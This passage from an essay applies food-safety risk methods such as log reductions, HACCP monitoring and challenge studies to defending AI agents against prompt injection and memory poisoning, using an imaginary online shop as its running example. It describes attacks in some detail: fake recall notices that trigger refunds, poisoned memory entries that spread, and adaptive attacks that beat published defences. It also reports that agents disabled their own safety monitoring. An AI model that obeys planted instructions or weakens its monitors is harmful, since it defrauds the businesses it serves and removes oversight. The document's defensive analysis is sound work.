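For example, suppose a soup starts with 1,000 *Listeria* bacteria per gram (H₀ = 3). Cooking reduces the count by six logs, and any survivors then multiply a hundredfold in the fridge (ΣI = 2). The result is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, or one bacterium in every ten grams. If the objective is 100 per gram (FSO = 2), the soup is well within it.

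The same calculation works for an agent, as this example with illustrative numbers shows. A hypothetical company runs support agents for thousands of online shops. The agents take in a million documents a day, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 100 attacks. A filter catches 99% of them and lets one through. An agent saves that document in its memory and reads it 50 times in later conversations, which makes 50 exposures.

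The company also needs an objective for how many successful attacks it will tolerate. Governments start from the amount of illness they will tolerate and work back to a permitted level of contamination in food, using data on how many people a given dose makes ill. If the company will tolerate one successful attack every 100 days, and its model obeys one in 100 of the planted instructions it reads, then its model can read one a day.

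| Term | Example | Log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|
| H₀ | 100 attacks a day | 2 |
| ΣR | The filter lets through 1 in 100 | 2 |
| ΣI | Agents read the survivor 50 times | 1.7 |
| H₀ − ΣR + ΣI | 50 exposures a day | 1.7 |
| FSO | 1 exposure a day | 0 |

The company misses its objective by a factor of 50. It could improve the filter to catch 99.98% of attacks, which would be very difficult. Or it could stop the agents from saving untrusted text, which would remove the 1.7 logs of growth and meet the objective exactly. Without the formula, a team might have worked on the filter instead.

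This calculation gives only an average, and the 50 exposures aren't independent, because they all involve the same text. If the text doesn't work on the model, it will probably fail most of the 50 times, but if it does, it may succeed repeatedly. An average of one successful attack every two days might therefore mean a few months with almost none, then many in one afternoon.

The starting level, H₀, is also very uncertain. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, a million documents would contain about eight injections rather than 100. But one attacker with a script could send 1,000 malicious tickets in a morning. A feed mill can estimate H₀ by sampling its soymeal, and the contamination it finds doesn't depend on how well its heater works. For an agent, H₀ may rise when ΣR falls, because attackers tend to send more of whatever is working.

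### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A filter can make the opposite mistake too. Suppose the same filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious documents | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 clean documents | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter raises about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about 99 are real. At one minute per alarm, reviewing them would take 21 employees working eight-hour shifts. More than 99% of what they read would be harmless complaints about kettles, and people who do that all day start clicking "allow" out of habit. If the filter deleted flagged documents automatically, the company would save the wages but lose about 10,000 legitimate documents a day.

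A false-alarm rate of 1% is not unusually bad. Gong and Deng's action gate had a higher rate, although an agent may read many documents for each action it proposes.

The problem is the base rate, the share of documents that are malicious. If one document in two were malicious, as might be the case in a test set, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. At one in 100, half would be. At one in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. To estimate the burden of running a filter, a builder therefore needs its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and a headline accuracy figure is not much help.

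A second filter that checks only the flagged documents can reduce the number left to review. If it has the same error rates as the first filter and its errors are independent, it leaves about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones, which one person could review in a morning. Adding it also means missing roughly one more attack a day.

Kill steps raise no false alarms because they treat every item alike. The drawback of a quarantined reader is the work it rules out, as with Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent.

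### When the layers fail together

Security companies often recommend several layers of defence, and the formula appears to support this. Two filters that each provide a two-log reduction should together provide four logs. In the example, they would cut 100 attacks a day to 0.01, or one every 100 days, before counting any growth in memory.

The chance that an attack gets past both filters is the chance that it gets past the first, multiplied by the chance that an attack that got past the first also gets past the second. The filters' log reductions can be added only if getting past the first doesn't change an attack's chance of getting past the second.

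Adding up the log reductions from separate treatments can badly overstate their combined effect. Pasteurising milk twice does almost nothing extra to *C. botulinum* spores, because whatever let them survive the first treatment lets them survive the second. FDA is cautious about adding up log reductions for juice. It lets citrus processors count treatments to the surface of the fruit towards the required five-log reduction, but processors who rely on this must also test the finished juice for *E. coli*. The rule doesn't require that test of companies that treat the juice itself.

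Two filters are likely to share weaknesses, since developers often train them on similar collections of attacks. Suppose both are poor at spotting instructions in Welsh, and half of the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second. One attack a day reaches the second filter, so one gets through every two days. The second filter has reduced attacks by 0.3 logs instead of two. Each attack that gets through is read 50 times, so the company has an average of 25 exposures a day, compared with one every two days if the filters were independent.

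An attacker who has found a way past the filter changes the total more. Suppose one person sends ten of the 100 daily attacks, using a wording that always works. The filter still stops 99% of the other 90, so 0.9 of those get through along with all ten of the attacker's. Those 10.9 attacks a day lead to 545 exposures after storage in memory. The filter's reduction has fallen from two logs to just under one, although the filter and its score on the old test set haven't changed. If the attacker prepared the wording against both filters, adding the second one doesn't stop those ten attacks.

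Layers that work in different ways are less likely to fail on the same input. A gate that checks whether a refund matches an order doesn't use the wording of the ticket, so a phrase that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the gate. Even so, the only way to find out how much a layer adds is to measure it with the others in place.

A control that works well with one model may be less effective with a newer one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example, though it concerns mistakes in difficult office tasks and not injections. OpenAI tested a policy that tells the model to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (a reduction of 0.7 logs), but only from 6.8% to 4.3% with GPT-6 Astra (0.2 logs). If the policy had worked equally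 well with Astra, the rate would have fallen to about 1.3%. Astra probably already avoided many of the mistakes that the policy used to prevent. The policy also reduced data leaks with the older model but made no real difference with Astra (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it).

The effect of safeguards against injection varies too. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, reports that safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as a web-browsing agent from 80.41% to 7.43%, a reduction of about one log. VentureBeat reported a different test of the same model, in which the agent operated a computer through its screen and the attacker had 200 attempts. In that test, safeguards cut the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, or 0.14 logs.

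### What the latest figures measure

The example assumed that the model obeys one planted instruction in 100. Developers now publish figures for this, but they measure several different things.

OpenAI's internal test measures how often individual attacks fail, using an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses in its models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, released in September 2026, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement of about 1.3 logs. However, OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train Astra, so the test partly measures resistance to a familiar style of attack.

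GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, did noticeably worse, with 2.87% of indirect injections succeeding, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If OpenAI ran the same test on both models, a company that switched from Astra to Sol would lose more than a log of protection even if its filters stayed the same. The 99.99% that OpenAI reports for both models is for direct attacks, which the user types, so it is of little use in estimating the risk from a poisoned web page.

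A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan estimates the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate computers. Astra's figure was 8.5% with its safeguards on, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27.0%. Fifteen independent attempts at the earlier 0.21% rate would give about 3%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the higher figures. Gray Swan's attacks are probably also harder to resist than OpenAI's.

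The 15-attempt figure can't simply be converted into a rate for a single attempt, because attempts aren't independent either. In the screen test of Opus 4.6, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would have been practically certain. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

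Anthropic's results look better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. This demonstrates a reduction of about 1.6 logs. To demonstrate the five logs that the juice rule requires, a developer would need to run around 300,000 attacks with no successes. Microbiologists can extrapolate along a straight line beyond their counts, but nobody has found a comparable line for language models.

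PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security company, puts attacks into longer pieces of professional work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are based on ones the company's researchers found in real products. They succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against Astra, and 10.0% against both Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Many other models did far worse, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at 50.0%, and Grok 4.5 at 91.4%.

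| Model | Attacks that succeeded | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Average over single queries, OpenAI's automated attacker |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Indirect injections, OpenAI's figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | At least one success in 15 attempts, Gray Swan, safeguards on |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Success after 15 attempts, Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 129 browser scenarios, Anthropic |
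| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | Professional tasks, FrontierBreach |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | Professional tasks, FrontierBreach |

Opus 5 did better than Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark and slightly worse on FrontierBreach, although the second difference is within the margin of error. PromptArmor sells protection for agents and advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than anyone else's. This gives it a reason to look for weaknesses, but doesn't make the results wrong. Google argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, and it tests with the strongest attacks it can make.

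The imaginary company wants no more than one successful attack every 100 days. If its agents use Astra, the number of exposures it can allow depends on which benchmark is closer to the truth. At OpenAI's 0.21%, it can allow nearly five a day (FSO = 0.7). At FrontierBreach's 7.6%, it can allow only one every seven or eight days (FSO = −0.9). If the filter works as advertised and nothing is saved to memory, there is one exposure a day, which comfortably meets the first objective but is almost eight times what the second allows.

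If the agents do save what they read, the 50 exposures a day are too many by either benchmark's figure, so the company can act without settling which benchmark is right. It can forbid agents to write untrusted text to memory. This limit is structural, so the harness can check it on every write.

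## Monitoring during operation and action when a limit is broken

The fourth premise was that people or software can check each limit during operation and act on every breach. For example, a rule against saving untrusted text to memory works only if something checks every write and somebody knows what to do when untrusted text is saved anyway. For agents, checking the limits is easier than acting on breaches.

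### Readings that arrive in time

In HACCP, monitoring means measuring a control while the process is running, early enough to do something about the food. A cook monitors by checking the chicken's temperature before serving it. A manager who reviews the temperature log on Friday is verifying, and may find that the cook skipped Tuesday's check, but only after the chicken was served.

A harness can record far more than a kitchen can, because what the model reads and requests passes through the harness. The readings for one ticket in the online shop might look like this.

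| Step | What the shop can record | What the reading can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket or web page arrives | Source, time, an exact copy | Everything that follows |
| The filter checks it | Score, threshold, version of the filter | The model reading it |
| The model proposes a tool call | Tool, recipient, amount, what the model had read by then | The action |
| The gate decides | Rule applied, allowed or refused | The action |
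| The tool returns a result | The result and where it came from | Later actions only |
| The agent saves a note | The note and the documents behind it | Later use of the note |
| The accountant reconciles refunds | Refunds with no returned goods | A repeat |

The gate is the last check that can prevent the harm. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a working example, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, extracts the text from its arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules before anything runs. In a test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Forty-eight hand-picked attacks are too few to show how many would get through in practice, but they show that a check at this point can stop attacks before they run. Aegis also records the tool, its arguments, its output, the time and the decision in a signed chain that reveals any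 later tampering.

A refused call deserves attention even though it did no harm, because something prompted the model to make it. Like a positive dust sample in a Swedish feed mill, the refusal is a sign of contamination somewhere upstream. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends that software that blocks an action also identify the contaminated source and keep it out of memory.

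Operators can also delay some actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that holding actions that affect outside systems in a buffer until software has validated them reduced irreversible mistakes. Food companies do something similar when they keep a batch in the warehouse until the laboratory results come back. Refunds often take days to reach a bank account anyway, so the shop could hold each one for an hour with little downside, as long as its filter doesn't raise 10,000 alarms a day.

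### A monitor the agent can't switch off

Unlike food being checked with a thermometer, an agent that can edit code or settings may be able to change the software that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An attacker who controlled an agent would have even more reason to try to weaken the monitoring.

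In 1972 James Anderson, a consultant to the US Air Force, set out three criteria for a "reference monitor", the part of a system that decides who may do what. It must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies these criteria to AI agents, using a monitor that checks every tool call and decides without a language model. A language model would be too large for people to verify. It would also have to process the attacker's text, which might manipulate the monitor as well as the agent.

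Builders can put the monitor in several places. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, describes gateways that intercept traffic between the harness and its tools. It also describes programs such as AgentSight, which run outside the agent's process and match the model's traffic against events in the operating system's kernel. That kind of monitor could detect an agent that writes a small program to open a connection that bypasses the gateway. The shop's support agent can't run programs, so a gateway and a log that it has no permission to edit would probably be enough.

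Monitoring during operation looks sound, at least for agents with a few narrow tools, but action when a limit is broken depends on people. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert from a monitoring tool, in the weeks before its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

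### Sixty-nine warnings at Boar's Head

In a much worse example from the food industry, a 2024 outbreak linked to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, infected 61 people with the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Sixty went to hospital and ten died. ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* reports that inspectors logged 69 instances of noncompliance at the plant in the year to 2 August 2024. The plant nevertheless kept operating until late July.

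*Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) lists nine dates between February and July 2024 on which inspectors found meat residue on surfaces at a Boar's Head plant during checks before production started. The federal Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) found that the plant had to restore sanitary conditions after each finding, but that repeated lapses could still let *Listeria* grow or persist. In effect, the plant cleaned up 69 problems separately. Officials said that the company's corrective actions had followed the rules.

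In *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*, the food-poisoning lawyer Bill Marler quotes a 2022 federal assessment of the plant. The assessment warned that the plant's violations could affect the safety of its food if it didn't deal with them adequately, but then concluded that no follow-up visit was necessary. After the outbreak, FSIS said that inspectors should consider whether repeated findings add up to a failure of the whole system, and promised to train them to recognise one.

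The violations that FSIS describes are failures of sanitation, which is a prerequisite programme, rather than of HACCP monitoring. Its review identifies the danger of contamination after cooking, and doesn't report that the plant undercooked its liverwurst or broke any other critical limit. American rules allow plants to control *Listeria* in three ways on cooked meat that is exposed again before packing. A plant can treat the meat a second time and also add something that slows the bacteria's growth, do just one of these, or rely on sanitation alone, as Jarratt did.

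The usual response to a lapse in hygiene is to correct the practice and leave the food alone, which is reasonable when a later step will kill the bacteria. At Jarratt no later step would, so a dirty surface could make the meat unsafe. The inspectors' records were also good evidence that sanitation alone was not controlling *Listeria* to an acceptable level.

Product testing missed the contamination, even though FSIS sampled the plant's products every month, the highest frequency in its routine programme. On 24 and 25 July, during the outbreak, FSIS officers took 81 samples at the plant. The only positive came from a pallet jack, a trolley for moving pallets, that was used in both the raw and the ready-to-eat areas. All 20 product samples were negative, although health officials in Maryland had found *Listeria* in an unopened package from a shop. Swedish feed mills have sampled their dust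 for decades, and FSIS has now tested environmental sampling inside plants and is extending it across the country, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*.

The online shop could repeat this failure even with a perfect log. Suppose its filter catches the same trick in 69 tickets in a year, and each time an employee deletes the ticket and closes the alert. Every alert gets a response, but nobody investigates who is sending the tickets or how many got past the filter. The shop could guard against this by setting a limit on the number of breaches, so that a third alert of the same kind in a month sends the team back to the hazard analysis. If the shop relies on least privilege alone to control a hazard, an employee who finds that the agent has had too much access should remove the excess access and review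 what the agent did with it.

### The two halves of a corrective action

NACMCF asks companies to correct the cause of a failure and decide what happens to the food they made during it. Suppose a dairy checks its pasteuriser every hour, and the reading is fine at ten but too low at eleven. Repairing the heater protects the milk processed afterwards. But nobody knows when the fault began, so the dairy must also hold all the milk processed since ten.

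The longer the time between readings, the more the company may have to hold. A gate that checks every refund takes a reading on each one, but only for the rules it enforces. If an attack gets past the gate and the filter without an alert, the last good reading may be the accountant's from weeks ago.

Suppose the shop's agent reads a fake recall notice on Monday and saves a note that every buyer of a certain kettle is owed a refund. On Thursday the accountant notices 40 refunds for kettles that nobody sent back. A reasonable response would take the following steps in order.

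1. **Stop the agent and revoke its credentials**, the keys that let it use the payment and email systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts containment first because it works even when nobody yet knows where the bad text is. It also recommends cutting outside connections and making shared storage read-only.
2. **Save the evidence.** The shop copies the logs, the memory and any summaries before anybody starts cleaning up.
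3. **Quarantine the input.** The shop keeps a copy of the web page where employees can study it and no agent can read it.
4. **Find everything derived from it**, including notes, summaries and messages to other agents.
5. **Undo the actions**, as far as possible. Some of the 40 customers may have had a real complaint, so an employee has to look at each refund.
6. **Repair the process, then restore access gradually**, with new credentials and a small trial first. If the repair is just to block that one web page, the next fake notice will work too.

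Software can do the first three in seconds. Finding the derived text and undoing the actions are much harder.

### Poisoned memory

Poisoned memory resembles what food scientists call recontamination, in which cooked food can become contaminated again by touching a dirty knife. An agent saves part of a hostile page, and in a later session the harness returns that text as existing knowledge. The text may no longer carry any sign that a stranger wrote it, and a filter that screens only incoming pages won't check it again.

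Security researchers demonstrated such attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock service in 2025. By May 2026, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) had reported that outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users. The assistants could act on these facts even after the outside content was gone.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes by which text can get into an agent's memory. The text may include an instruction to remember something. The agent's standing instructions may require it to save whatever seems important. The harness may have the model summarise a long conversation, including the hostile text, to save space. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that an attacker added.

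Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model in each. Attacks got into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and into Hermes's 67% of the time. Attacks that got in influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Combining the two rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves text more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. The test used a single, fairly old model, so the gap between the agents is more informative than the rates.

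Injection filters were a poor defence. The best of four caught 68% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it caught only 42.5% of those with no suspicious wording. One such attack was a sentence in a network guide saying that re-entering a password at a certain address was standard procedure. DataFilter, the trained filter from the discussion of control points, flagged 23% of the attacks and 53% of the harmless inputs.

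A bad entry can also produce more bad entries. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in one tool result and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, saving to memory after each. They distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, where it retrieves a later entry that also contains the poison. The software left retrieved memories out of each new save, so the poison couldn't spread by direct copying. It spread because agents acted on it or repeated it, and then saved a record of what they had done.

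All five memory systems in the study showed both effects. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Luna ran the agent, and another model had refined the attacks against each system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Of those, tasks that retrieved a new copy | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 37% | 9% |
| Letta | 72% | 54% | 46% |
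| Mem0 | 72% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | 93% | 52% | 30% |

So in roughly half of the tasks that retrieved the poison, deleting the original entry at that point would still have left at least one copy for the agent to read.

An attack may not affect the agent's behaviour until a later session. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the refined attack in only 4% of the sessions in which the text arrived, but in 30% of runs it obeyed at least once in a later session. A monitor that checked only the first session for bad behaviour would usually have found none.

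Poisoned memories have less effect when an agent's memory is fuller. When the agents already had about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation in memory and their tasks covered several kinds of work, they obeyed the planted instructions in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs, which would matter to a shop whose agent handles thousands of tickets.

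### Lot codes for text

Food companies put a lot code on each package and record which ingredient lots went into it. When a supplier reports bad milk powder, the company can look up every tin that contains it. The equivalent for an agent is a provenance record of where each memory came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that stores four provenance fields with every entry: the agent that wrote it, the connection it arrived through, the trust level the system assigned to that agent at the time, and every later change. An operator can then isolate everything that one agent wrote. The shop would also need a field for the ticket or web page that the note came from.

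Provenance appears to be the best tool available for cleaning a poisoned memory. *memorywire* (2026), a proposal for a common format for agent memory, reports a test in which researchers added 30 hostile entries to a memory store and tried seven ways of recovering. Their score was

recovery = H(eradication, utility) × resistance

where H is the harmonic mean, eradication is the share of the poison removed, utility is the share of good memories kept, and resistance measures whether the poison stays away afterwards. The harmonic mean is zero if either part is zero, so neither doing nothing nor wiping the whole memory earns any points. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, with 0.64 out of 1. It removed four of the five kinds of attack. The fifth hid an instruction inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source, and no automatic method removed it without destroying the memory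 too. The proposal's answer is to quarantine such entries for a person to examine.

Deleting by source works only if the record of sources survives. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that lossy summarising erases the history needed to delete everything derived from an entry. A meat company can't pick one bad carcass out of mince made from 40, so it recalls the whole batch. The shop could do the same with a summary of 40 tickets by attaching the list of tickets to it, deleting the summary if one of them turns out to be hostile, and writing a new one from the other 39. This takes some extra storage and time, but nobody has to trace an idea through a paraphrase, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists as an open problem.

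Recalls also grow when a company hasn't kept its products apart. On 26 July 2024 Boar's Head recalled about 207,500 pounds of liverwurst and other meats made on the same line. Four days later it recalled everything the plant had made since 10 May, more than 7 million pounds. No walls separated the production lines, and pallet jacks moved between all of them, according to the government's *Revised Notice of Suspension* (2024). An agent with one shared memory for all customers has the same problem. If the shop kept a separate memory for each customer, a poisoned ticket could affect only that customer's later tickets, and the recall would be small.

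Finally, a memory entry marked as invalid has to be kept from the model. Many memory systems mark outdated entries this way but still store them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five systems an old policy and its stricter replacement. Two of them, Graphiti by default and Mem0 with one setting changed, returned the cancelled policy every time and ranked it above the new one. The agents then took the action that only the old policy allowed in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. A prompt to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, since nothing in the text showed which fact was superseded. Withholding the marked entries before the model could read them reduced it to zero. The entries were an organisation's own old rules rather than attacks, but a poisoned note that was marked as invalid and left in the store could have the same effect.

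### Actions that stay done

Cleaning an agent's memory doesn't reverse actions it has already taken, such as issuing a refund, and may not fully reset the agent. Servers that run language models often keep some earlier calculations to save time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that calculations left over from cancelled work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. A full rollback has to clear these calculations, the session history, and any unfinished writes to memory.

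Undoing an action's effects outside the agent usually means taking a second action that compensates for the first, such as charging a customer again after a false refund. A recent system called Planarian records a compensating action for each change as the agent makes it, and runs these actions if the operator rolls back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this requires a compensating action to exist and to work.

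Recovery can also cause damage. Suppose the shop's harness requests a refund and the connection fails before the payment service replies. If the harness restores an earlier state and tries again, the customer may get two refunds. It is safer to treat the refund as uncertain until the payment service confirms whether it went through.

There is little research on this. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offer any form of rollback, and the survey found none that reported how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. The memorywire test, from the same month, is a start, but it covers only the agent's memory, not its actions.

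Food companies can't undo much either. Boar's Head got back about 2.6 million of the 7 million pounds it recalled (Aleccia, 2025, *USDA inspectors found insects, slime and ‘general filth’ at Boar’s Head plants*). For agents that change their own configuration, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends practising the recovery procedure before it is needed, identifying the actions that nobody can reverse, and putting stricter controls on those in advance. The same advice applies here. The shop can often correct a refund to a known customer, but not an email that sends order records to a stranger, so the gate should hold that email even if it lets small refunds through.

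## Testing whether a control works

A gate meant to hold suspicious emails may let them through, perhaps because somebody wrote the rule for an older version of the email tool. The online shop wants to find this fault before a thief does. Finding it depends on the fifth premise, that evidence can show whether a control works.

### Validation and verification

Validation means gathering evidence, before a control is used, that it can do what the plan says. Verification means checking, while the control is in use, that people are following the plan and that the plan is working.

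For apple juice, validation could be a laboratory experiment to check that six seconds at 71°C achieves the required five-log reduction. For verification, a supervisor routinely compares the plant's thermometer with a reference thermometer, measures the pump speed and reads the day's records.

The team validates the shop's filter by attacking it as hard as they can before launch and measuring how many attacks get through. They verify it by checking every week that it is on, that its version and threshold are the ones they tested, and that it still blocks a known injection.

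A company needs both, because a juice plant could heat every carton to 50°C for six seconds, keep perfect records, and still kill hardly any pathogens.

### Harmless stand-ins

Laboratories can work with live *Salmonella*, but it is too dangerous to bring into a working factory, so factories often test a roaster with a harmless stand-in. This is called a challenge study. For almonds, the usual stand-in is a strain of *Enterococcus faecium* that survives heat on the nuts at least as well as *Salmonella* does. Staff coat some almonds with it, send them through the part of the roaster that heats most slowly, and count the surviving bacteria. If 10 million bacteria per gram go in and 100 come out, the roaster has achieved a five-log reduction, and it should do at least as well against *Salmonella*.

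The agent equivalent is to plant harmless test injections in the shop's inputs. An employee could place an order from a test account and include an instruction in the delivery note, asking the agent to email a made-up order record to an outside address that the shop secretly owns. If the email arrives, the control has failed, but nobody has lost anything. The shop can run a large set of these tests before launch as part of validation, then a few each week as verification. The weekly tests also check whether employees notice the alert and respond. Each test needs a unique code so that the shop can find and delete any trace of it in the agent's memory.

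The comparison with almonds fails in two ways. First, a stand-in has to be at least as hard to kill as the real hazard. A laboratory can establish this for *E. faecium* by heating it and the pathogen and comparing how well they survive, but nobody can rank injections this way, because how hard one is to stop depends on the defence. Second, a model may go along with an obviously harmless request that it would refuse if it looked like theft, so the test request should look dangerous to the agent but be harmless.

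The other difference is the number of trials. Each gram of almonds carries 10 million bacteria through the roaster, so a few samples can measure a five-log reduction directly, whereas each seeded ticket is a single trial. Sending the same ticket 10 million times would measure the agent's response to that wording very precisely but would reveal little about its response to other wordings.

### How much a clean sample proves

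Suppose a share *p* of the items in a batch is contaminated. A randomly chosen item is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, a run of *n* clean samples would be quite a surprise, so an inspector can exclude a contamination rate of *p* or higher at 95% confidence. The condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and the lowest rate that *n* clean samples exclude is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

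| Samples, all clean | Lowest contamination rate excluded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 samples, dividing three by the number of samples gives nearly the same answer. Bryan's 2002 article in Food Safety Magazine gives 75% for three samples, but this is too high. If three-quarters of a batch were contaminated, three samples would all be clean only 1.6% of the time.

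The rule shows why endpoint testing so often misses hazards, as it did at the Swedish feed mill. If one scoop of feed in 1,000 contains *Salmonella*, an inspector who tests 60 scoops has only a 6% chance of finding any.

It also assumes that the test never misses contamination. If a laboratory detects only half of the contaminated samples, 60 clean results rule out contamination rates above about 10%, instead of 5%. Tests on agents have the same weakness when software decides whether an attack succeeded, because the software can be wrong.

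The most important assumption is that the samples come at random from the batch people will eat. Attacks on an agent don't meet this condition. If the shop tries 299 English injections and none succeeds, it can exclude a success rate above 1% for English injections of that kind. The result doesn't apply to injections in Welsh. If the 299 were all rewordings of one idea, they may provide little more evidence than a single sample. And a thief who learns what the shop tested can send something else.

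A very large test can still be narrow. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran roughly 40,000 trials in which language models graded documents that contained hidden instructions. The injections had negligible effects on most leading models, but older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini raised their grades by nearly 20 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that most leading models now resist simple injections when grading. However, Gemini 3 Pro was still vulnerable to wordy injections near the beginning or middle of longer papers, so the result depended on details that a smaller study could easily have left out.

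### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. The best-known study of how such attacks affect published results is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and tried much harder to break them.

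In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored how close it came to the attacker's goal, and used the score to propose a better one. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. In another, the researchers trained the model that proposed the texts on the scores. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand. For each defence, they picked the method that seemed most likely to work.

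These are the results for eight of the defences, all of them meant to stop injections.

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
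| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A classifier screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | The agent runs again without the user's request, to see if it makes the same tool calls | 95% |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate against the two prompting methods had been as low as 1%, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign had been 2%. If an attack always worked on an unprotected model, a 2% success rate would be a reduction of 1.7 logs, while a 96% success rate would be a reduction of about 0.02 logs, which is practically nothing.

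An automated search for attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. With that knowledge, the search found texts that were harmless during MELON's second run.

The human competitors together succeeded in all of the selected scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A team that runs only an automated attack before launch could miss nearly a third of the weaknesses that a determined group of people would find.

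These numbers may not apply directly to a shop. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the classifiers they let the search see each classifier's confidence score, whereas a thief who opens support tickets sees only the replies. They chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The percentages also describe a search that can keep trying, so they shouldn't go into the food safety formula as the chance that a single ticket succeeds. A filter that a skilled attacker can always beat may still stop most unskilled ones, and Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful but limited.

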